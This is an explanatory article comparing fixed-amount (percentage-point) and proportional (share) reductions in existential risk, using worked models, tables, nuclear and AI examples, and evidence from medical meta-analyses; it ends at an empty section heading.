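# Whether efforts to reduce existential risk remove a fixed amount of it or a fixed share

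## Two ways to describe a cut in risk

Existential risk is the probability, over a stated period (often a century), of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its possible sources include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Proposed remedies include better disease surveillance, smaller nuclear arsenals and research on how to control AI systems. To compare these remedies with one another, or with something like bed nets against malaria, an analyst has to say how much each remedy would lower the risk. Some analysts subtract a fixed number of percentage points, while others remove a fixed share of the existing risk. This choice can determine whether the same work is worth more in a dangerous century or in a safe one.

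### The risk before the intervention

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains why extinction is only part of the definition. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. In both cases, humanity would survive but lose most of its future.

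Estimates of the risk depend partly on which outcomes they count. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, while the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites both figures in its article *The case for reducing existential risks* and notes that Ord also counts catastrophes from which survivors could never truly recover. That difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear.

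The baseline risk, r, is the probability of catastrophe in the period if nobody makes the intervention in question. It already includes the effects of whatever other people are doing, so it differs from the risk in a world without any precautions. If one project cuts a risk from 20% to 10%, the next project has a baseline of 10%.

### One cut, two descriptions

A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages, while a percent change is that difference divided by the starting percentage. The Journalist's Resource, a site that advises reporters, cites a column by the mathematician John Allen Paulos about a plan to divert part of the American Social Security tax. The plan would have lowered the tax from 6.2% of income to 4.2%, a cut of 2 percentage points, or 32 percent. News stories usually gave the diverted part as 2%.

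The same two measures apply to existential risk, and each gives rise to a rule about what an intervention does:

- A fixed-amount cut removes the same number of percentage points whatever the baseline. It takes the risk from r to r − d, where d is the amount.
- A proportional cut removes the same share whatever the baseline. It takes the risk from r to (1 − f) × r, where f is the share.

Writers on existential risk often call these absolute and relative reductions. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses "risk difference" for the gap between two risks and "relative risk reduction" for the share removed.

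Any single cut in risk with known start and end points can be described as both an amount and a share. A fall from 20% to 10% removes 10 percentage points, which is half the risk. A fall from 2% to 1% removes 1 percentage point, which is also half the risk. The amount removed (d) equals the share removed (f) multiplied by the starting risk (r), so anyone who knows r can work out d from f or f from d.

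| Cut | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 10 | 50% | 80% to 90% |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 50% | 98% to 99% |
| 20% to 19% | 1 | 5% | 80% to 81% |

The fall from 2% to 1% is therefore equivalent to a fall from 20% to 10% when measured by share, and to a fall from 20% to 19% when measured by amount. The philosopher David Thorstad uses both comparisons in *High risk, low reward*, and explains that someone might prefer the second because halving a risk of 20% may be much harder than halving a risk of 2%. Arithmetic on the percentages can't confirm or refute that claim, because it is about how much work each cut takes.

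Cutting the risk by a constant share does not raise the chance of survival by a constant share, as the last column of the table shows. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by an eighth, from 80% to 90%. Halving a 2% risk raises it by about a hundredth, from 98% to 99%. The word "relative" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says relative to what. Cochrane likewise warns reviewers of medical trials that replacing an event with its opposite, such as counting survivals instead of deaths, only changes the sign of a risk difference but can substantially change a ratio of risks.

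The share of risk removed also depends on which risks are counted and over what period. Ord's rough estimate for the next hundred years is a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics and a 1 in 6 risk from all sources. Halving the pandemic risk would remove about 1.7 percentage points, which is 50% of the pandemic risk and, if the separate risks add up, 10% of the total. The period matters in a similar way. If each of the next two centuries carries a 20% risk, the chance of catastrophe in at least one of them is 36%. Halving the first century's risk alone lowers the two-century risk to 28%. This removes half of the first century's risk and a little over a fifth of the two-century risk, and the reduction in percentage points also differs, at 10 for the first century and 8 for the two together.

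### What "a 10% reduction" means

Everyday language blurs this distinction. If the risk is 20%, "a 10% reduction" could mean cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, or by ten percentage points, to 10%. The second cut is five times as large as the first. In general, the percentage-point reading is larger by a factor of 1/r, where r is the baseline risk, so the confusion matters more when the baseline is lower. The factor is five at 20% and fifty at 2%.

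Even people who know the distinction well can confuse the two kinds of reduction. A post in Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* uses a fall in risk from 20% to 18% to illustrate a 10% relative reduction, then repeats it as one of its examples of a 10% absolute reduction. A reader commented that the absolute example should be 20% to 10%, and Thorstad accepted the correction. The same passage also mislabels the formula r − f as "relative" instead of "absolute", which the reader did not mention. The working paper behind the post, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), gives correct examples, in which a 20% relative reduction lowers a risk from 10% to 8% and a 20% absolute reduction lowers a risk from 30% to 10%.

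Confusing percent with percentage points can matter more in an estimate than in a blog post's worked example. The article from 80,000 Hours suggests that $100 billion could reduce existential threats "by over 1%" over the next century. It then calculates the benefit of "a one percentage point reduction" as about 100 million lives among the ten billion people of the present generation, at $1,000 each. That calculation is correct only for percentage points. The same article puts the chance of extinction in the next century at over 3%, and one percent of a 3% risk is 0.03 percentage points. Taken literally, "1%" would therefore mean about 3 million lives saved at about $33,000 each, more than thirty times the cost per life.

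Researchers use both descriptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 about the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, and Thorstad observes that the calculation makes sense only for an absolute reduction. In a 2017 analysis of biological threats, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie supposed that $250 billion of spending would remove 1% of the risk, meaning a share of the existing risk.

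### Carrying an effect to another baseline

Stating the risk before and after a project easily clears up this kind of confusion. A substantive disagreement arises when someone applies an effect known, or assumed, at one baseline to another. Suppose a project would cut a risk from 20% to 10%. If the effect is proportional, the project would cut a 2% risk to 1%. If the effect is a fixed amount, the project would have to cut the 2% risk by ten percentage points, which is impossible.

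The two rules cannot both be right, because removing the same share f of two different baselines removes a different number of points from each, unless f is zero. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) make this point about medical trials in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. If a treatment has some effect and the baseline varies from study to study, at most one measure of the effect can be truly the same in every study. In their example, a treatment always removes a quarter of the risk, so it takes patients at 80% down to 60%, a cut of 20 points, and patients at 20% down to 15%, a cut of 5.

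Both rules can also be wrong. An intervention might hold something else constant, such as the factor by which it divides the odds of catastrophe, or it might follow no simple rule. The fixed-amount rule also has an unstated limit, since it can apply only where the baseline risk is at least as large as the cut. Cochrane gives the example of a ten-point reduction applied to patients whose risk is only 7%, which would leave them with a probability of minus 3%. Within that limit, the fixed-amount rule may still be the better description.

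For existential risk, people carry effects to a new baseline in three situations.

**The same risk at another time.** The danger of nuclear war rises and falls with relations between the nuclear powers. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and even". During that crisis a Soviet submarine captain, believing that war had begun, ordered a nuclear torpedo fired at the American fleet. The captain needed the consent of other senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the consent rule lowered the chance of war in that crisis from 40% to 30%. How much does it do in a calm year, when the chance without it might be 1%? Removing a quarter would leave 0.75%. Removing ten points is impossible, so anyone who expects a fixed amount would have to mean a far smaller one, and would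 need some other way to learn its size. (Nuclear war is not itself an existential catastrophe, and Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe by that route is only about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. The problem of carrying the effect over is the same.)

Ord puts the risk from unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity, at about 1 in 10, three times his figure for engineered pandemics. Suppose a foundation believes that spending a certain budget on AI safety would lower the AI risk from 10% to 9%, and it wants to estimate what the same budget would do for pandemics. On the fixed-amount rule, the pandemic risk falls from 3.3% to 2.3%, and the two grants reduce risk equally. On the proportional rule, it falls from 3.3% to 3.0%, and the AI grant reduces risk three times as much. The foundation may have good reasons to reject both rules,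 since the work in the two fields has little in common. But if it uses a rule of thumb such as "this much money buys a tenth of the problem", it is implicitly applying the proportional rule.

**Two people may disagree about the size of the same risk.** Estimates of p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe, vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that industry leaders such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put it below 1%, in a statement listed in the references of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% judges that a licensing law for AI developers would reduce it to 18%. That cut can be described as a tenth of the risk or as two percentage points. If a colleague puts the risk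 at 1%, cutting it by a tenth would leave 0.9%, but a cut of two points would be larger than the colleague's entire estimate.

Unlike the others, this last situation involves only one world and one law, and the baselines are two people's estimates of the risk. How the law's effect carries over from one estimate to the other depends on why the two people disagree. The colleague may think that dangerous systems will probably not exist this century, but that the law would work as well as anyone hopes if they did. Then the law removes the same share of a smaller risk. Or the colleague may think that developers will make their systems safe without any law, in which case the law might remove a smaller share of that smaller risk. Sometimes the two people only seem to disagree. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, estimates may diverge because they concern different circumstances, and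 then the two people are estimating different risks.

A single team can face the same problem when it is unsure of the baseline. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models to estimate how many biological catastrophes to expect in a century. According to Thorstad, the results ranged from 0.0000016 to 0.02, a more than ten-thousandfold spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1% cut in all three, so the number of catastrophes prevented varied by the same factor, and the estimated cost of saving a year of life varied with it. If they had assumed a fixed amount instead, all three models would have given the same cost.

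Medical researchers can test whether a treatment removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share by giving it to patients at high and low risk and counting the outcomes. No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can make this comparison for existential risk. Even the baseline risk from AI is a matter of judgement. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, estimates rest on theoretical argument and expert opinion about unprecedented events.

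## How the choice changes the value of reducing risk

Reducing existential risk is valuable because of the future that humanity keeps by surviving. The continuation value, C, is the expected value of that future, given that humanity survives the period in question. Suppose for now that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. Then the future is worth (1 − r) × C in expectation without an intervention, and (1 − r′) × C with an intervention that lowers the risk from r to r′. Subtracting one from the other gives

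value gained = (r − r′) × C

which is the fall in risk, in percentage points, times the continuation value. A fixed-amount cut is therefore worth d × C, and a proportional cut is worth f × r × C.

The assumption that catastrophe leaves nothing is not very restrictive. If the survivors would still have a future worth R, C − R replaces C. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord estimates that at most about a tenth of the original value could remain after anything that counts as an existential catastrophe. If a tenth did remain, the gain would be 10% smaller.

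Ord instead writes the gain as a factor on the chance of survival. In his example, the near-term risk is 20%, and an intervention raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. This multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. The risk had already reduced that value to 0.8C, so the gain is 0.01C, the same answer as before.

The baseline can affect this calculation in two ways. The size of a proportional cut, f × r, depends directly on it. The baseline may also affect C, because someone who thinks this century is very dangerous may think the same of later centuries, in which case surviving this one is worth less. Most of the disagreement about high and low baselines comes from this second effect.

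### The same risk in every century

In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) described a simple model in which the value of reducing risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used it to find which further assumptions would make that value vast. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) credited the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and extended it. *High risk, low reward* is the later version of Thorstad's paper.

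In the model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, for ever, and every catastrophe is an extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

That comes to 4v at a risk of 20%, 49v at 2% and 999v at 0.1%. Dividing it by the chance of surviving this century, 1 − r, gives the continuation value, C = v/r, which is 5v at 20% and 50v at 2%.

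A proportional cut is then worth f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the baseline risk r. Halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v if the baseline is 20%, and from 49v to 49.5v if it is 2%. The cut from 20% removes ten times as many percentage points, but each point protects a future worth a tenth as much. A fixed-amount cut is worth dv/r, which falls as the baseline rises. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v at a 20% baseline and 0.5v at 2%.

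Neither kind of cut can be worth more than v, because f cannot exceed 1 and d cannot exceed r. If the risk stays the same every century, extinction is eventually certain, and making one century perfectly safe delays it by one century on average. Thorstad uses this limit to argue against what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

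*High risk, low reward* then takes up the objection that a high risk may be harder to halve, so it would be fairer to compare cuts of one percentage point. Thorstad answers that this makes matters worse for the "pessimist", someone who puts this century's risk very high, say at 20%. The value of the reduction changes from fv, which is the same at every baseline, to dv/r, which falls as the baseline risk r rises. A cut of the same number of percentage points is then worth a hundred times more at a baseline of 0.2% than at 20%.

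The algebra is right, but the hundredfold figure applies only to cuts of up to 0.2 percentage points, because a cut of that size would eliminate the lower risk entirely. A cut of 0.1 points would halve the lower risk and remove one two-hundredth of the higher one. One can doubt that any single programme of work would do both, but Thorstad's answer doesn't depend on that. He only works out what follows if the objector is right that efforts remove a fixed amount of risk.

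The objection that a high risk is harder to halve cannot help the pessimist in this model. With C = v/r, cutting the risk from r to r′ is worth (r − r′)/r × v, which is v times the share of the risk removed, whatever rule determines the size of the cut. If a high risk is harder to halve, the same work removes a smaller share of it and is therefore worth less. For pessimism to make the work more valuable, the same work would have to remove a larger share of a high risk than of a low one, which depends on whether high risks are easier to reduce.

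Making later centuries more valuable doesn't help the pessimist's case either. If the value of a century grows linearly, C becomes v/r², so a 10% relative cut in risk is worth 0.5v when the baseline risk is 20% and 5v when it is 2%. Thorstad finds that under quadratic and cubic growth, the value of the cut falls even more steeply as baseline risk rises.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán lets both risk and value vary from year to year but keeps the assumption of proportional cuts because they build in diminishing returns. For example, if each round of effort removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first round lowers it from 20% to 18%, a drop of 2 percentage points, and the second lowers it to 16.2%, a drop of 1.8. This supports the proportional rule for successive rounds of effort in one world. It gives less support for applying the rule across two worlds that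 start at 20% and 2% before any effort, because the easy work may still be undone in both.

Economists call the link between r and C discounting, because benefits that may never arrive count for less. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) works through this link for several kinds of decision-maker, from a selfish individual to a planner who adds up the welfare of all generations. For someone who cares about descendants, births can make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction. If the population is constant, the planner discounts the future at exactly the rate of extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to prevent it.

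That conclusion comes from C alone. Growiec and Prettner's equations contain no term for how much a preventive project would lower the risk. If the project cuts the risk in a single period by a fixed share, the r's cancel as before, and a higher risk does not change the incentive. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, in which people who believed that a project would lower the underlying risk could approve it and, at the same time, fear extinction less.

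### A single dangerous century

If the risk is high in this century only, C depends on the risks of later centuries and not on this century's r. This changes the ranking of the two kinds of cut. A fixed-amount cut is worth dC at every baseline, while a proportional cut is worth frC, which is therefore ten times as large at a baseline of 20% as at 2%.

The table compares this case with constant risk. It sets the continuation value, C, at 1,000v, which is what C would be if every century after this one carried a 0.1% risk.

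| Model | Baseline risk | Value of a one-point cut | Value of a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 20% | 0.05v | 0.1v |
| Constant risk | 2% | 0.5v | 0.1v |
| One-off risk, C = 1,000v | 20% | 10v | 20v |
| One-off risk, C = 1,000v | 2% | 10v | 2v |

Under constant risk, the value of a cut depends only on the share of the risk it removes, while under one-off risk it depends only on the number of percentage points removed. The baseline therefore makes no difference to the value of a proportional cut under constant risk or a fixed-amount cut under one-off risk. In every case in the table, though, the baseline matters for at least one of the two kinds of cut.

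The researcher Carl Shulman is a prominent defender of the view that risk will fall. In a 2022 comment, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *time of perils*, he gives reasons to expect a very low risk within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. Settlements in space would protect humanity from local disasters, and AI that shares human goals would block threats from AI that does not. Advanced technology would also make policies stable, so the same AI police systems might enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a state. A probability of one half would halve the continuation value, which would still be enormous. For someone with these beliefs, the value of reducing risk is roughly proportional to the number of percentage points removed during the dangerous period, as in the lower half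 of the table.

The same reply applies to the total risk over all time. If the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe is 10%, halving it saves 5% of the value of the future. If that chance is 1%, halving it saves only 0.5%. Constant risk gives a different result because the total is then 100% at any baseline above zero, and work done in one century delays the catastrophe without lowering that total. Under one-off risk, the same work may prevent the catastrophe entirely.

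Ord's remarks on great-power war show how much this can matter. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out such a war for the coming century would cut total existential risk by about a tenth. On his estimate of 1 in 6, that would cut the risk by 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. For a listener who accepts the tenth but puts total risk at 1%, the cut would be 0.1 percentage points. If the danger is one-off and the two agree about C, Ord should value ruling out the war about 17 times as highly as the listener does. If each expects their own estimate of total risk to hold in every century, both should value it at 0.1v.

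The constant-risk result compares worlds, or people's estimates of the world, in which every century is more or less risky. It does not apply to a choice between two dangers in the same world. A foundation choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention faces the same C either way, so on Ord's figures, removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth three times as much as removing a tenth of the pandemic risk, under either model. Likewise, an event like the Cuban missile crisis hardly changes the prospects of later centuries, so a precaution that always removes the same share of the risk is worth more during the crisis than in a calm year.

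### Several dangerous centuries

The time-of-perils model, in which risk stays high for N centuries and then drops to a low level, lies between these two cases. One-off risk is the case where N = 1. The name comes from a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about civilisations that acquire the power to destroy themselves and either learn to limit it or perish.

Suppose that an intervention removes a share f of this century's risk and does nothing to later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. To reach safety, humanity must also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N − 1). If a safe future is worth S, the improved chance of reaching it is worth

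f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The intervention also makes humanity more likely to gain the value of the remaining dangerous centuries. This adds fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N], which is always less than fv, so this gain matters little when S is large.

A higher baseline risk r now has two opposing effects. A proportional cut removes more percentage points, but humanity is also more likely to perish in a later dangerous century. The derivative of r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) with respect to r is (1 − r)^(N − 2) × (1 − Nr), so the value of reaching safety through a proportional cut rises with the baseline up to r = 1/N and falls beyond it. The peak is at a risk of 50% per century with two dangerous centuries, 20% with five, and 2% with fifty.

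*High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut at a baseline risk of 20% for several lengths of the dangerous period. The first row below repeats those figures for a later risk of 0.1% per century, and the second applies the same formula to a baseline of 2%.

| Number of dangerous centuries | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 20% | 16.0v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
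| Baseline of 2% | 2.0v | 1.9v | 1.7v | 1.4v | 0.8v |

The cut is worth more at the higher baseline if the dangerous period lasts twelve centuries or fewer, and more at the lower baseline if it lasts longer. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterwards, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

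The value of a fixed-amount cut depends more simply on the baseline risk. Its main term, d × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S, falls as r rises whenever there is more than one dangerous century. With five dangerous centuries, raising the baseline from 2% to 20% lowers the value of a one-percentage-point cut from about 9.3v to 4.1v, but raises the value of cutting 10% of the existing risk from about 1.9v to 8.3v.

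### What a high estimate implies about later centuries

The models so far treat the path of future risk as known. Two replies to Thorstad start from the fact that nobody knows it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, begins with the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that constant rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The essay treats the figure for a century as plausible but the figure for 10,000 years as much too low, and attributes the error to the assumption of a fixed rate. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI is a transition, and the risk from it may not persist if humanity survives. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible,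 it poses no risk in any century.

Even someone who assumes the rate is constant should be unsure what it is. The essay cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. The expected future is about 1,000 years at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, for an average of 5,500. Calculating the length from the average rate would give only about 1,800 years. The lower rate accounts for most of the expected future, and therefore for most of C.

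*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar argument in response to Thorstad's paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Its author supposes a 10% chance that humanity can in principle reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that, after one catastrophe has been averted, nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. Under these assumptions, reducing risk is about a hundred times less valuable than it would be if safety were guaranteed. The author considers that loss tolerable because the possible future population is so large.

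The reply aims to show that reducing risk is still very valuable. It also has a consequence for the baseline. Let p be the probability that risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one, and suppose that otherwise it stays at r for ever. Then

C = p × 1,000v + (1 − p) × v/r.

Multiplying by f × r gives the value of a proportional cut, f × [p × r × 1,000v + (1 − p) × v], which rises with r for any p above zero. Multiplying by d gives the value of a fixed-amount cut, which falls as r rises for any p below 1. If p is 10%, a 10% cut is worth about 2.1v at a baseline of 20% and 0.3v at 2%, while a one-point cut is worth about 1.0v at 20% and 1.5v at 2%. If p is only 1%, the 10% cut is worth about 0.3v at 20% and 0.12v at 2%, and the one-point cut about 0.15v and 0.6v. Even a small chance of lasting safety after this century therefore breaks the exact cancellation that makes proportional cuts equally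 valuable at every baseline, and makes them worth more at the pessimist's higher baseline.

This holds only if p is the same at both baselines, and it may not be. Suppose a pessimist puts this century's risk at 20% because humanity seems bad at handling powerful technology. That is a reason to expect high risk next century too, and so to lower p. But p would have to be much lower to reverse the result. If an optimist puts this century's risk at 2% and p at 10%, the 10% cut is worth less to the pessimist than to the optimist only if the pessimist's p is below about 1%.

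Thorstad's case against the time of perils can be read as an argument for such a drop. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people new means of destruction, and future technology will be more powerful. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting safety anyway. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this claim not detailed enough to support a manyfold fall in risk.

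The second comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety, causing risk to fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer that others pay for it.

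The third reason is settlement of other planets. Thorstad grants that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000. A small colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of the Earth.

These objections answer Shulman's point about space, at least for the next few centuries, but not his points about AI, because Thorstad expressly sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. That argument matters most to many pessimists, since AI also accounts for a large part of their estimate of the risk. If humanity's main danger is a single transition to superintelligent AI, and surviving it would bring protection against most other dangers, then r can be high this century and C can still be very large. *Extinction risk and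 longtermism* cautions that some risk might persist after the transition unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Someone who instead expects a long contest between rival systems should use a larger N, and with enough dangerous centuries, a high baseline again lowers the value of a proportional cut.

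## When a preventive measure removes a fixed share

The consent rule on the Soviet submarine of 1962 illustrates how a proportional cut can arise. If the second officer refuses a quarter of the captain's orders to fire, the rule lowers a 40% chance of a launch to 30%, and a 4% chance to 3%. It prevents fewer launches when captains give fewer orders, because the officer can only stop an order that the captain has given.

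More generally, suppose a catastrophe would happen with probability r, and a measure would stop it with probability f, whatever its cause. The catastrophe then happens only if something sets it off and the measure fails, so the risk falls from r to r × (1 − f), a proportional cut.

The consent rule would instead remove a fixed ten percentage points only if the officer refused one order in four when the chance of an order is 40%, one in two when it is 20%, and every order when it is 10%. In general, a measure that cuts a risk r by a fixed amount d must stop a share d/r of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and that share rises as r falls. Some measures may work like that, but a single barrier against a threat normally doesn't.

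*Causal Analysis of Absolute and Relative Risk Reductions*, by Meder, Wu and Rebitschek, puts this argument in terms of causal models. The fixed-amount rule corresponds to a linear model, in which the background causes add to the probability of the outcome, the preventive measure subtracts from it, and neither contribution depends on the other. The proportional rule corresponds to a "noisy-AND-NOT" model, in which the outcome occurs if the background causes produce it and the measure does not block it. In that model, the share removed equals what the psychologist Patricia Cheng called causal power, the probability that the measure would prevent the outcome if nothing else interfered.

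### One vaccine at several baselines

Their main example is the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19. In the trial, 162 of the 18,325 people who received a placebo (0.88%) fell ill, compared with 8 of the 18,198 vaccinated people (0.04%). The vaccine therefore removed 0.84 percentage points of risk, or 95% of it. The table applies both figures to groups with different baseline risks. The last row represents a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, and assumes that every unvaccinated volunteer would fall ill.

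| Risk without the vaccine | Risk with it, if it removes 95% | Risk with it, if it removes 0.84 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025% | −0.34% |
| 0.88% (the trial) | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.16% |
| 100% | 5% | 99.16% |

Among 1,000 health workers with a 10% baseline risk, the proportional rule gives 5 cases after vaccination and the fixed-amount rule gives about 92. The two rules agree at the original trial's baseline. The fixed-amount rule underestimates the vaccine's effect at higher baselines and overestimates it at lower ones, and below 0.84% it produces negative probabilities.

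Meder and colleagues call the proportional prediction correct, which it is if the vaccine works as their model assumes and the health workers differ from the trial's volunteers only in how likely they are to catch the virus. A rule that divides the odds of illness by a constant factor would also avoid the negative probabilities in the table, so avoiding them doesn't show that the proportional prediction is correct.

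### What has to be true of the measure

The physician and statistician Mindel Sheps argued in 1958 that doctors should compare numbers of deaths when a treatment reduces risk, and numbers of survivors when it increases risk. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), an article about this work, several people reached the same idea independently, including an entomologist measuring the effect of insecticides in 1925. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) works out the conditions under which Sheps's advice gives a stable measure.

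Their example is penicillin, which can prevent rheumatic fever in people with a streptococcal throat infection. Penicillin removes the same share of the risk in two groups of patients if three conditions hold. It must be enough on its own to prevent the fever in the patients it helps, such as those with a susceptible strain. It must never cause the fever. The factors that determine whether it works must be equally common in both groups and unrelated to the factors that make the fever likely without treatment. If one group has a higher baseline risk because resistant strains are more common in it, penicillin will remove a smaller share of the risk there.

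The consent rule could fail in the same way. In a severe crisis, the second officer may be as convinced as the captain that war has begun. The rule would then stop a smaller share of orders just when orders are most likely.

The requirement that the measure cause no harm also matters, because harms follow a different pattern from benefits. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Russian roulette. Playing once kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived the month. This adds nearly 17 percentage points to the risk of death among healthy people, but almost nothing among people who are almost certain to die anyway. In both groups, it multiplies the chance of survival by five sixths.

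The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine may remove a fixed share of the risk of COVID-19 but add a nearly fixed amount to the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which vaccinated people were 3.2 times as likely to develop myocarditis. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk would predict a risk of 3.2%. But the study also implies that the vaccine caused myocarditis in only about 27 of every million people who would otherwise have escaped it. On that basis, the patient's risk would rise to only about 1.003%.

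A measure against existential risk can also do both. If it stops a would-be catastrophe with probability f, and causes one with probability h where none would have happened, the risk becomes

r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × h.

If a measure removes 50% of the existing risk but has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, it cuts a 20% risk almost in half, to 10.4%, but a 2% risk only to about 1.5%. Below a baseline of about 1%, it raises the risk. The proportional rule therefore overstates the benefit of any measure that could itself do damage when the baseline risk is low.

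### Evidence from medical trials

Doctors can check the proportional rule by comparing patients with different baseline risks. Colnet and colleagues use figures showing that blood pressure drugs lowered the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in patients with moderately high pressure and from 1.5% to 0.9% in those with mildly high pressure. The drugs removed 40% of the risk in both groups. The cuts were 8 and 0.6 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, and about 167 in the second.

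One example that fits neatly proves little, so statisticians have compared three measures of treatment effect across thousands of meta-analyses, each of which combines several trials of the same treatment. The risk difference is the number of percentage points removed. The risk ratio is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the same way. A constant risk ratio means that treatment removes a fixed share of the risk, and a constant odds ratio means that it shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount.

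In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002), the statistician Jonathan Deeks examined 114 meta-analyses. Treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome reduced its risk by the most percentage points in trials where the outcome was most common, as we would expect if each treatment removed a fixed share of the risk.

Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysing 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane's library. For each one they calculated I², which estimates the share of variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than chance. I² was zero for about 56% of risk ratios and odds ratios, but for only 48% of risk differences. The risk difference had the higher I² in about 40% of the meta-analyses and the lower in only 10–15%.

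This is evidence against the fixed-amount rule, but it has some weaknesses. I² is unreliable when trials are few or events are rare. Zhao and colleagues also mention the objection that standard tests can be expected to reject a constant risk difference more readily than a constant odds ratio. And trials can vary for reasons unrelated to their baselines.

Murad, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations*, tested whether a treatment's risk ratio or odds ratio varies with baseline risk, which is how often the outcome occurs in the untreated group. They divided the trials in each of 27,692 meta-analyses, covering about 227,000 studies and 25.7 million patients, into groups with low, medium and high baseline risk. The ratios differed significantly between the groups in 12–25% of the meta-analyses, depending on the method.

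Differences turned up more often in meta-analyses with more studies or a wider range of baselines, which suggests that many of the others had too little data to reveal one. It would therefore be too optimistic to conclude that four treatments in five have a constant ratio. The proportional rule looks like a reasonable first guess for a medical treatment, and a better one than a fixed amount, but it doesn't hold for every drug.

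### Risk ratios or odds ratios

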